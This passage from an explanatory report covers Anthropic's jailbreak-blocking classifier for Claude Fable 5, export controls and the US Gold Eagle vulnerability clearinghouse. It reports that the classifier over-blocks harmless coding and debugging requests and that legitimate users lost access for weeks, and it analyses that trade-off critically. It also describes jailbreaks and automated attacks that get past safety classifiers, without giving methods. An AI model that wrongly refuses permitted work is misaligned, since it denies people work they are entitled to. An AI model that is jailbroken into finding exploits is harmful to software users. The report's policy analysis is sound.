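Anthropic nevertheless trained the classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that the center reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, which confirms that someone outside Anthropic examined them but does not confirm the 99% figure.

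Anthropic largely blocked one jailbreak technique. It left the model able to find vulnerabilities, an ability Anthropic wants defenders to have. The company expects people to find other jailbreaks, as Franco did with automated attacks.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests under its own safeguards. Even so, the classifier is better at restricting access to Fable 5's more advanced abilities than to this information.

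Legitimate users lost access to both models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic concedes that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no number. Even a small error rate could affect many people. If one coding request in 10,000 were an attack, a classifier that caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests would interrupt about 100 harmless requests for every attack it stopped.

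Anthropic argued afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, which is one reason it proposed its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. These promises are voluntary and apply only to Anthropic.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government also has a new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), ten days before the controls on Fable 5. The order puts the Treasury in charge, working with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteer. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, Gold Eagle is to coordinate the search for software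 vulnerabilities, confirm them, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches.

The White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, on 14 July. An official quoted in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) said that engineers from industry and government would "triage, prioritize and fix" vulnerabilities. However, the clearinghouse can't order a company to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

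Gold Eagle mainly handles flaws that AI finds in other software. CISA uses it to check incoming reports and remove duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases on the existing VINCE platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA's advice to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure.

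Gold Eagle exists to process flaws like a bug that Fable 5 might find in a widely used program such as curl. A bug in an agent's harness could also qualify. A jailbreak that makes Fable 5 search for software bugs fits much less well, because the vendor may have no patch to distribute.

CISA's legal authority may be broad enough to cover jailbreaks. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a law that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A model's tendency to comply with a disguised request could meet that definition if the request gets past a classifier. CISA could therefore probably accept such reports without a new law, but the executive order did not give Gold Eagle that job.

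Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Luta Security, a disclosure consultancy, warned that "vulnerabilities don't resolve just because someone has identified them". It compared a disclosure programme without the staff and procedures to handle reports to an animal without a digestive system. The criticism applies even more strongly to model flaws, which engineers may not know how to repair.

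Companies may also hesitate to share what they know. Wiley Rein advised them to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would protect them from liability, and noted that the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

Finders who want CISA to act on an AI flaw will have to report it through a new platform after 17 November, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*. The platform is due to launch on 17 September. The center will keep the older VINCE portal, to which FLARE-AI connects. Unless FLARE-AI also connects to the new platform, its users will have to send CISA a separate report.
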